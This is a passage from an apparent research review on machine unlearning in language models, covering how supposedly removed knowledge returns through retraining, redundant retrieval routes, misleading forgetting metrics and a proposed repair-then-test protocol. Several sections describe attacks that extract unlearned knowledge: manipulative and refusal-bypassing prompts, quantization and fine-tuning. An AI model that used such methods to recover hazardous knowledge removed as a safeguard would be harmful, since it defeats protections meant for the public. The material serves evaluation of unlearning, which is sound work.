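The idea is much older than language models. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed that a small neural network could regain lost associations without being retrained on them. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) analysed the effect in a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units.

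Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a neural network 100 associations, each pairing one random string of ten zeros and ones with another. Once the network reproduced them all perfectly, they trained it on five new associations, which interfered with the old ones, and then retrained it on only some of the old ones. Early in the retraining, the associations left out improved very nearly as much as those included, even when only 10 of the 100 were included. The network couldn't have inferred the omitted answers from the retrained ones, because the pairings were random. This is essentially the held-out facts test that Deeb and Roger applied to unlearning 37 years later.

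Hinton and Plaut explained the result by the way associations share connections. Each association depends on many connections that also serve many other associations, so retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values. But they also found that the effect depends on how much the associations' inputs overlap. If two inputs are at right angles, retraining on one association does nothing for the other. Random inputs that average zero are nearly at right angles in a large network, so the transfer between associations shrinks as the network grows.

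With inputs between 0 and 1, as in their experiment, the transfer doesn't shrink. Such inputs have a positive average, so any two share a common part. The cosine of the angle between two random strings of zeros and ones, for example, is about 0.5. This common part plays much the same role as $g$ in the toy example, even though the associations are unrelated.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved more about when this happens. They studied a simple linear network with $n$ weights, damaged it with random noise, and then retrained it on $n_2$ of the associations it had learned. On average, the share of the error that this removes from the other associations is

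$$\frac{n_2}{n}.$$

With 100 weights and 90 retrained associations, the share is 90%. With 1,000 weights, it is 9%. Recovery is therefore strongest when the network has no weights to spare, the opposite of what we would expect if it came from extra copies. There is also a proof that relearning old associations restores more than learning new ones of the same kind, so the benefit isn't just a general effect of training.

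The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models, and it greatly underestimates recovery in one experiment. Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on other facts. If unlearning had scattered its damage at random over the model's eight billion weights, the formula would predict recovery of less than a ten-millionth. Many of those weights have nothing to do with the facts, so the correct prediction would be higher, but probably still far below 88%. The damage more likely lay along a fairly small number of directions shared by the facts.

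### What happens when a layer goes missing

None of this rules out copies, and there is direct evidence that language models have something like backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with seven billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts, and measured how the later layers responded.

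When researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. In the middle of the network, the later layers together compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. If the disabled layer had added 2 points to the score of "baseball", for example, the final score would fall by only about 0.6. The later layers compensated immediately, without any retraining. The model had also been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that other researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

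Only part of that 70% comes from a backup. Some of the late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer contributed less. At layer 23 of 32, this accounted for nearly all of the compensation. When one attention layer does take over from another, that suggests a second route to the fact rather than a second stored copy, because attention layers mainly move information around.

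In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked closer to where the facts seem to be. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model builds up information about Merkel, layer by layer, at the position of her name. The researchers let only a few layers work on that information and fed the others the activations for a different person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the excluded layers weren't needed. This gave them a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer, but only if they kept every layer in it. They then searched again, allowing the set to extend deeper into the network.

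The second search found a different set for 80.1% of 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the usual route was complete by about layer 5 on average, and the alternative by about layer 14. The alternatives were also longer. In about a third of cases, the model still gave the right answer when the researchers joined the beginning of one route to the end of the other.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can reach the same fact in more than one way. It is weaker evidence that the model stores the fact more than once, because the two sets of layers could overlap as long as they weren't identical, and both could include the layer that holds a crucial piece of the fact. Hochman and colleagues also say it's unclear whether a model ever uses the deeper routes in normal operation or they are leftovers from training. If they are leftovers, they are a good candidate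 for the unused copy that retraining might switch on, but the researchers didn't retrain a model to test this.

A model can also withstand the loss of a part without having a backup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found four independent mechanisms that contribute to the answer to prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", and each may be too weak to produce the answer alone. Suppose that each adds 1.5 to the score of "Italy" and that the best wrong answer has a score of 4. Italy wins by 6 to 4 with all four mechanisms and by 4.5 to 4 with three, but loses with two. Someone who deleted one mechanism and saw the same answer might infer that the model had a spare copy, even though no single mechanism could produce the answer.

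### Knowledge that turns up somewhere else

Other evidence comes from removing neurons and retraining the rest of the model. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used small models they had trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and removed the top half. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, this cut the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.915.

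The neurons most sensitive to place names were concentrated in the last layer before the cut and in an earlier layer afterwards. The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining.

The model could have learned the task again with the neurons it had left, because the retraining used the same kind of labelled text as the original training, including place names. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that it had a hidden copy of the knowledge. A neuron that already responds to "Egyptian" makes relearning easier, but it isn't a second record of where Damascus is. The experiment also had no comparison model that had never learned to mark places.

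In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing the half of the neurons most sensitive to place names lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the random neurons mattered more to the task than the chosen ones, the ranking probably didn't find the neurons this model relied on, though Lo and colleagues see the random cut as less specific damage.

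Researchers can trace where in a model a fact becomes available and then try to change the fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that edits often work best in places other than those that tracing identifies. This also seems, at first, to suggest that the model stores copies of a fact, perhaps one in the layer that tracing identifies and another in the layer where the edit works.

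Hochman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The model has to process a name through several layers before it can produce the fact, and an edit at any necessary stage can change the outcome. Editing a layer can therefore turn "German" into something else even if that layer stores nothing about Merkel's mother tongue. A single memory could explain the mismatch just as easily. The same caution applies to unlearning methods that edit one well-chosen layer, because changing the answer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

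### Many neurons or few?

Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. This is roughly what we might expect if the model kept complete copies of its facts. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and the researchers describe the model as recalling it through several human-readable paths. That looks more like a sum of related contributions than a set of duplicates, although the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

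One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fits the toy model well. It adds the name "John" in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Unlearning aimed at hacking tools could weaken this neuron, and later training on text about the Bible could strengthen it again. Some knowledge of the tool's name might then return, even if the model had no second copy of it and was trained on no further text about hacking. Nobody has tested whether this happens with this neuron.

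Other recent work finds that a small share of a model's neurons can control a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 100 of the model's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the verb's form. With about 200, the circuit (the set of neurons that does the job) passed two tests almost perfectly.

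One test keeps the circuit and sets all the other neurons to their average activity. The other, which bears more directly on backups, does the reverse. It disables the circuit and measures what is left:

$$C=\frac{m_{\text{without circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{intact}}-m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form and $m_{\text{none}}$ is that preference with all the neurons disabled. Say the intact model has a preference of 5 and the fully disabled one has 0. If a complete backup existed outside the circuit, the preference without the circuit would stay near 5 and $C$ would be about 1. The measured value was close to zero. For this behaviour, then, the remaining neurons held no backup that could take over at once.

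Grammar may differ from facts, because a model uses subject-verb agreement in nearly every sentence but may only rarely need Merkel's mother tongue. Arora and colleagues also traced a factual task, in which the model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer. This shows that a few neurons can control such an answer, but it doesn't rule out that others could have supplied it.

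Most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether the knowledge is stored in several places either. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model evidently doesn't need those neurons while the strong ones are working, but we would see the same result if some of them were backups that matter only when the strong ones fail.

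The findings of "many neurons" and "few neurons" conflict less than they seem to, because two hundred neurons are a tiny share of Llama's total but far too many for switching off one or two to break the behaviour.

### How much redundancy does the evidence require?

The recoveries after unlearning don't require several copies of the knowledge. Damage to a part of the model that many facts rely on explains why retraining on some facts restores others, and why training on unrelated text can sometimes do the same. It also explains why, in some models, one correction to the internal signals brought back hundreds of different answers. Copies could still have been present in all these cases.

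Storing knowledge in several places may also not protect it from gradient-based unlearning. Gradient ascent changes every weight that contributes to the answer, so it would damage two working copies together. An idle backup is unaffected at first because it contributes nothing. But if it takes over when the main route fails, as some layers did in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, it starts to contribute, and the next training steps will weaken it too. A copy would be spared only if it stayed idle throughout the unlearning.

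Backups matter more for methods that make one change and then stop, such as deleting a few neurons or editing a single layer. These methods don't test whether the rest of the model can still produce the knowledge. If the alternative routes in Llama and Qwen turn out to be usable, they would be a serious problem for this kind of removal.

Likewise, if the damage to a collapsed model fell on parts that all its answers share, the knowledge can survive whether the model stored each fact once or five times. Survival is therefore a poor reason to think a developer must wreck the whole model to remove every copy.

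### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to know where a fact was stored before unlearning and what it depends on after it returns. They could start with a few hundred independent facts and use Hochman and colleagues' method to find the layers that each fact normally needs. After unlearning, they would retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, once letting all the layers change and once freezing the layers that the facts normally need.

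If the held-out facts return even with those layers frozen, the memory there was probably intact and the damage was in later processing. If they return only when those layers can change, the memory was degraded and training restored it. In both cases, the recovered answers should still depend on the layers they originally needed.

To test for a copy, the researchers would disable the original layers in the recovered model and ask for the held-out facts again. If the model could now answer without layers it had needed before unlearning, retraining must have brought another source into use. Unlike the place names in the study by Lo and colleagues, the held-out facts would never have appeared in the retraining data, so the model couldn't have learned them afresh in a new place.

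Disabling whole layers can break the retrieval route for every fact, which would make a surviving copy look absent. Replacing a layer's activations with those for another person does less damage. Researchers should also run the same procedure on facts the model was never meant to lose, to see how much of any drop comes from the procedure itself. Deeb and Roger's birthday model would be a good first test, because the birthdays are known to remain in its early layers. If researchers can't detect a broken route there with this method, they shouldn't trust it on a model whose history is unknown.

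## What a fall in general performance tells someone checking a removal

A tester may receive a model that answers no questions about the target knowledge but also fails at most other tasks. Whether this damage is evidence that the knowledge is gone depends on what the tester would have seen if the knowledge had survived.

Suppose the tester starts out thinking removal and survival equally likely. In a working model, questions about the target might draw a blank 95% of the time if the knowledge is gone and 20% of the time if it survives. With these invented figures, a blank result raises the probability of removal to

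$$\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.20\times 0.5}\approx 83\%.$$

If the model can't write a sentence, questions will fail to elicit the knowledge whether or not it survives. The chance of failure is 100% in both cases, so the probability that the knowledge is gone stays at 50%. Damage therefore makes a failed search for the knowledge weaker evidence that it was removed.

The experiments give little sign that methods that wreck a model usually remove more knowledge, so the damage itself is little evidence of removal. Of the 11 collapsed Yi-6B models, 7 recovered after brief training. Sondej and Yang's 0.1% threshold would make damage a bad sign, but other groups found exceptions in both directions. A tester does best to treat the damage as roughly neutral evidence about the knowledge and as a serious problem for the test.

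### A perfect score for nonsense

Many benchmarks score a model's answer by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. If the right answer is "Her father was a florist", a model that knows this scores 1. A model that never learned it might write "Her father was a teacher" and score 0.8, because four of the five words match. A collapsed model that writes "running running running" scores 0. If a lower score is taken to mean better forgetting, the collapsed model ranks above the one that never had the knowledge.

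On the TOFU benchmark, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that competing methods scored far below a model retrained without the forgotten authors, because most of their answers were nonsense. A score well below the retrained model's is a sign of damage rather than especially thorough forgetting.

### How TOFU scores a model

Maini and colleagues score forgetting and general performance separately. Both scores use the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

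$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the right answer, the five $\hat a_j$ are wrong answers in a similar form, and the exponents correct for length. The rewording matters because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually likely. If the reworded answer scores 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25.

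Model utility, the score for general performance, covers the invented authors the model should remember, real authors, and facts about the world. Each of the three sets gets a ROUGE score, a probability score and a truth-ratio score of $\max(0,1-R)$. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers:

$$U=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}.$$

One low score pulls this mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give 0.30, while their ordinary average is 0.72. A model that writes gibberish has ROUGE scores near zero on all three sets, so its utility is near zero too.

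Forget quality compares the truth ratios on the forgotten questions with those of a never-trained model. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_n(r)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned and never-trained models have a ratio of at most $r$, the largest gap is

$$D=\max_r\left|F_u(r)-F_n(r)\right|.$$

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no difference.

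A collapsed model that gives every token the same probability has a truth ratio of exactly 1 on every question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports the truth ratio by itself and counts values closer to 1 as stronger forgetting, so this model would get the best possible score. But its forget quality would be low. If half of the never-trained model's ratios lie below 1, the gap between the two models' distributions of ratios is at least 0.5, and with 40 questions forget quality falls below 0.0001.

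A broken model with more scattered ratios could still match the never-trained model by chance, so model utility is the more dependable sign that a model is broken. Forget quality also depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.15 gives a forget quality of about 0.77 on TOFU's smallest forget set (40 questions) but about 0.0002 on the largest (400 questions). A high score on the smallest set may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference.

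### Scoring fluency separately

In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced S-MLLMUn Bench, a benchmark that deals directly with nonsense. They presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026. It tests models that take images as well as text, using 1,000 invented people, each with a computer-generated face, private details such as a salary, and a medical image of an eye.

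The researchers teach a model all the profiles, then make it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of them. They ask it for private facts, with or without the person's picture, and about what the picture shows, which it should still be able to answer. A judge model rates the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. It also gives a Meaningful Score, which measures only whether the answer is coherent, so a clear refusal can score well.

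*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes a model that, after treatment with an existing method, gave the same repeated word when asked where someone lived and what colour the person's hair was. Zenglin Shi, who leads the group, points out that a model barely able to express itself could get an excellent forgetting score if leaked facts were all that counted, which is why the group scores coherence separately.

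The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after it was told to forget 5% of the profiles. All scores run from 0 to 10.

| Model | Private facts to forget (with picture, text only) | Private facts to keep (with picture, text only) | Visible details | Meaningful Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 1.26, 0.60 | 1.21, 0.59 | 7.86 | 8.25 |
| After learning them | 6.38, 8.65 | 6.89, 8.88 | 7.79 | 7.87 |
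| Gradient difference | 0.02, 0.39 | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.00, 2.26 | 0.00, 2.26 | 0.03 | 7.91 |
| SMFA | 4.97, 5.74 | 5.97, 8.58 | 7.27 | 7.88 |

Gradient difference and KL minimisation score lower on the facts to forget than the model that had never seen the profiles. Their Meaningful Scores show that these low scores are misleading, so Zeng and colleagues leave both methods out when they mark the best results. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) leaves gradient difference out of its ranking for the same reason.

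Fluent answers alone don't show that a model's general performance is intact. TIES-Merging, which combines the weights of several models, produced a model that answered coherently but could no longer describe a picture. Only the questions about visible details reveal that failure.

The benchmark also subtracts the average score on the facts to forget from the average on the facts to keep. This gives 0.05 for gradient difference, 0.37 for the model before unlearning and 1.92 for SMFA, the group's own method. A model that has lost all its knowledge therefore scores no better than the original. SMFA trains the model to refuse and then cancels the weight changes that would most damage other knowledge. It is selective but doesn't come close to removing the facts, because its scores of about 5 and 6 on them are still far above those of the model that never saw them.

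A further test of SMFA, on another model, shows that disruption can easily be mistaken for forgetting. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract the forgotten facts with four kinds of manipulative prompt, but all four lowered the accuracy scores. With distracting material in the prompt, for example, accuracy on text-only facts fell from 5.64 to 3.89. The weights were the same in every case, so the prompts must have made the model worse at answering without removing any knowledge.

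### Cheap tests on a collapsed model

Testers often begin with methods that need little or no training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tests four of them in an appendix, using the collapsed Yi-6B model that the researchers also repaired with different kinds of text. The model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning.

| Attempted recovery | Forget accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
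| Storing the weights in 4 bits each | 0.00 |
| Five worked examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03 |
| A standard prompt for getting past refusals | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.21 |

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, can undo unlearning when the edits are small. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.3 and erases the edit. Larger edits can survive the rounding. Worked examples and new wording help only if the model can still process them, and this model couldn't predict any tokens correctly, even common words.

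The four low-compute tests therefore missed an ability that even training on unrelated text largely restored. A tester who relied on them would have been most confident that the removal had worked in the most damaged model. The experiment covers one model and one unlearning method, but the tests should fail for the same reason on any model that can't produce coherent output.

Membership tests can also mislead on collapsed models. They estimate whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's least likely tokens. The usual score is the chance that the test ranks a text from one group above a text from another, so 50% is no better than guessing. For one Yi-6B model that never recovered, the score fell from 70.8% to 26.1% after unlearning, then rose to 74.5% after fine-tuning on the forget set, although the model's accuracy on that set was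 still only 2.1%. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* explains that probabilities can recover at different rates for the two groups, which separates them again without restoring any useful knowledge.

### Cheap tests on working models

Prompting is much better at recovering the targeted knowledge from models that still perform well after unlearning. Gupta and colleagues used unlearning to remove knowledge of two of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then had another model write eight kinds of manipulative prompt and revise the ones that failed. A judge model rated how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

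| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Tests that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3 |

Without unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5% of tests. The three methods with forget quality above 0.9 reduced that rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026) describes this as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery.

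The difference in forget quality between RMU and NPO is smaller than it looks. With 40 questions, $D$ can only change in steps of 1/40, and the scores of 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to $D$ values of 5/40 and 6/40, a difference of one question.

The leak rates are probably too high as estimates of surviving knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. In one error, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that called an author's parents an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Some facts are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a leak is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, and a model that had never read about him might well guess Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for a model never trained on these facts, so it isn't clear how much of the 73–84% comes from guesses and judging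 errors.

Part of the gap may also arise because forget quality is calculated from probabilities, not from the text the model writes. The prompts closest to plain questions produced leaks in 77.5–85% of tests, so the models may have answered many ordinary questions as well. Translated questions produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, by a measure based on overlapping words. The study covers one small model and two fictional authors, so it can't show how often real personal or hazardous information would leak. But it does show that a model can get an excellent forget-quality score and still state many of the facts.

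### Equal damage and better metrics

Comparing methods is difficult when they cause different amounts of damage. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes mixing each unlearned model with the original:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}.$$

The researchers adjust $\alpha$, which sets how much of the original model's weights is mixed back in, until all the methods score the same on material the model should keep. They then compare how much each method has forgotten. A method that forgets a lot only by wrecking the model loses its advantage, because it needs a larger share of the original weights to reach that score. *GRU* (2025) compares gradient ascent and NPO this way, with the models keeping 85%, 90% or 95% of their performance on retained material.

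Mixing is a fair way to rank methods, but it doesn't work well as a check for removal because the original weights contain the target knowledge. Adding them back could restore that knowledge even if unlearning had removed every trace of it.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) brings together 16 evaluations and more than 450 saved models to test whether each metric is faithful and robust. A faithful metric distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that don't. If a robust metric indicates that the knowledge is gone, relearning or quantization won't easily reverse that result. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied this approach to 13 metrics for models that take images. The two best overall were BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust than the truth ratio.

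These rankings offer little guidance on collapsed models, because *Open-MMUnlearning*'s robustness test excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its general performance. Word overlap ranked first among the remaining models, but it gives gibberish a perfect forgetting score. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting.

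### Repair first, then test

A sound check would begin by restoring the model's general performance. The tester would do this by fine-tuning it on neutral data, which contains neither the target facts nor anything that implies them. The tester would then ask about the target, since wrong answers before this point could be due to the general damage. If the model still failed to answer, the tester could go on to manipulative prompts and a held-out facts test.

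The repair has to use enough unrelated text. The smallest amount did not improve the collapsed Yi-6B model's accuracy, and it lowered the mean PCA distance only from 31.7 to 31.0. With ten times as much text, the distance fell to 9.1 and most of the accuracy returned. A tester who stopped at the smallest amount would have wrongly concluded that the removal had worked.

Two comparison models would make the result much easier to interpret. The first starts untrained and gets only the same neutral training, which shows how many questions a model can answer without the knowledge. The second still has the target knowledge but is equally damaged from forgetting something else. For example, to check whether a model has lost virology, a tester could use the same method to make a copy of the original model forget medieval history until its general performance fell just as far.

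The results for 100 four-choice virology questions might look like this:

| Model | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Never trained on virology | 25 | 25 |
| Copy that forgot medieval history | 26 | 80 |
| Tested model, if the knowledge mostly survived | 25 | 70 |
| Tested model, if it was mostly removed | 25 | 27 |

Before the repair, the copy does no better than the tested model, even though nobody tried to remove its virology. With $K_t$, $K_n$ and $K_d$ for the repaired scores of the tested, never-trained and equally damaged models, the share of knowledge that survived is roughly

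$$\frac{K_t-K_n}{K_d-K_n}.$$

This gives 82% in the first case and 4% in the second. Comparing the first case with the original model would give only 69%, because that counts lingering general damage as removal. If the damaged copy reached only 30 after the repair, the test would be worthless, since the repair couldn't bring back even knowledge that nobody had targeted.

Matching the damage is the hard part. The collapsed Yi-6B models had similar scores but very different prospects of recovery, so a tester should use several damaged copies and compare their activations as well as their scores. The repair might also overwrite some of the target knowledge, as distillation seems to do in UNDO. The damaged copies help account for this because they go through the same repair.

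Published studies have taken some of these steps:

| Study | Neutral repair before the test | Never-trained model with the same training | Equally damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* | In some runs | No | No |
| Klochkov | Yes | No, scored without the repair | No |
| *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* | Yes, on school mathematics | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, by distillation as part of UNDO | Yes | No |
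| Deeb and Roger | No, trained on other forgotten facts | For invented birthdays only | No |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Yes, on the retain set | Yes, for image classifiers | No |

Training a model that never saw the target knowledge takes a lot of compute, but some such models already exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without hazardous biology in their data, so a tester could apply unlearning to an unfiltered model and compare it with a filtered one. The equally damaged model takes much less compute, since it needs only one extra unlearning run and one extra repair, but none of the studies in the table included one.
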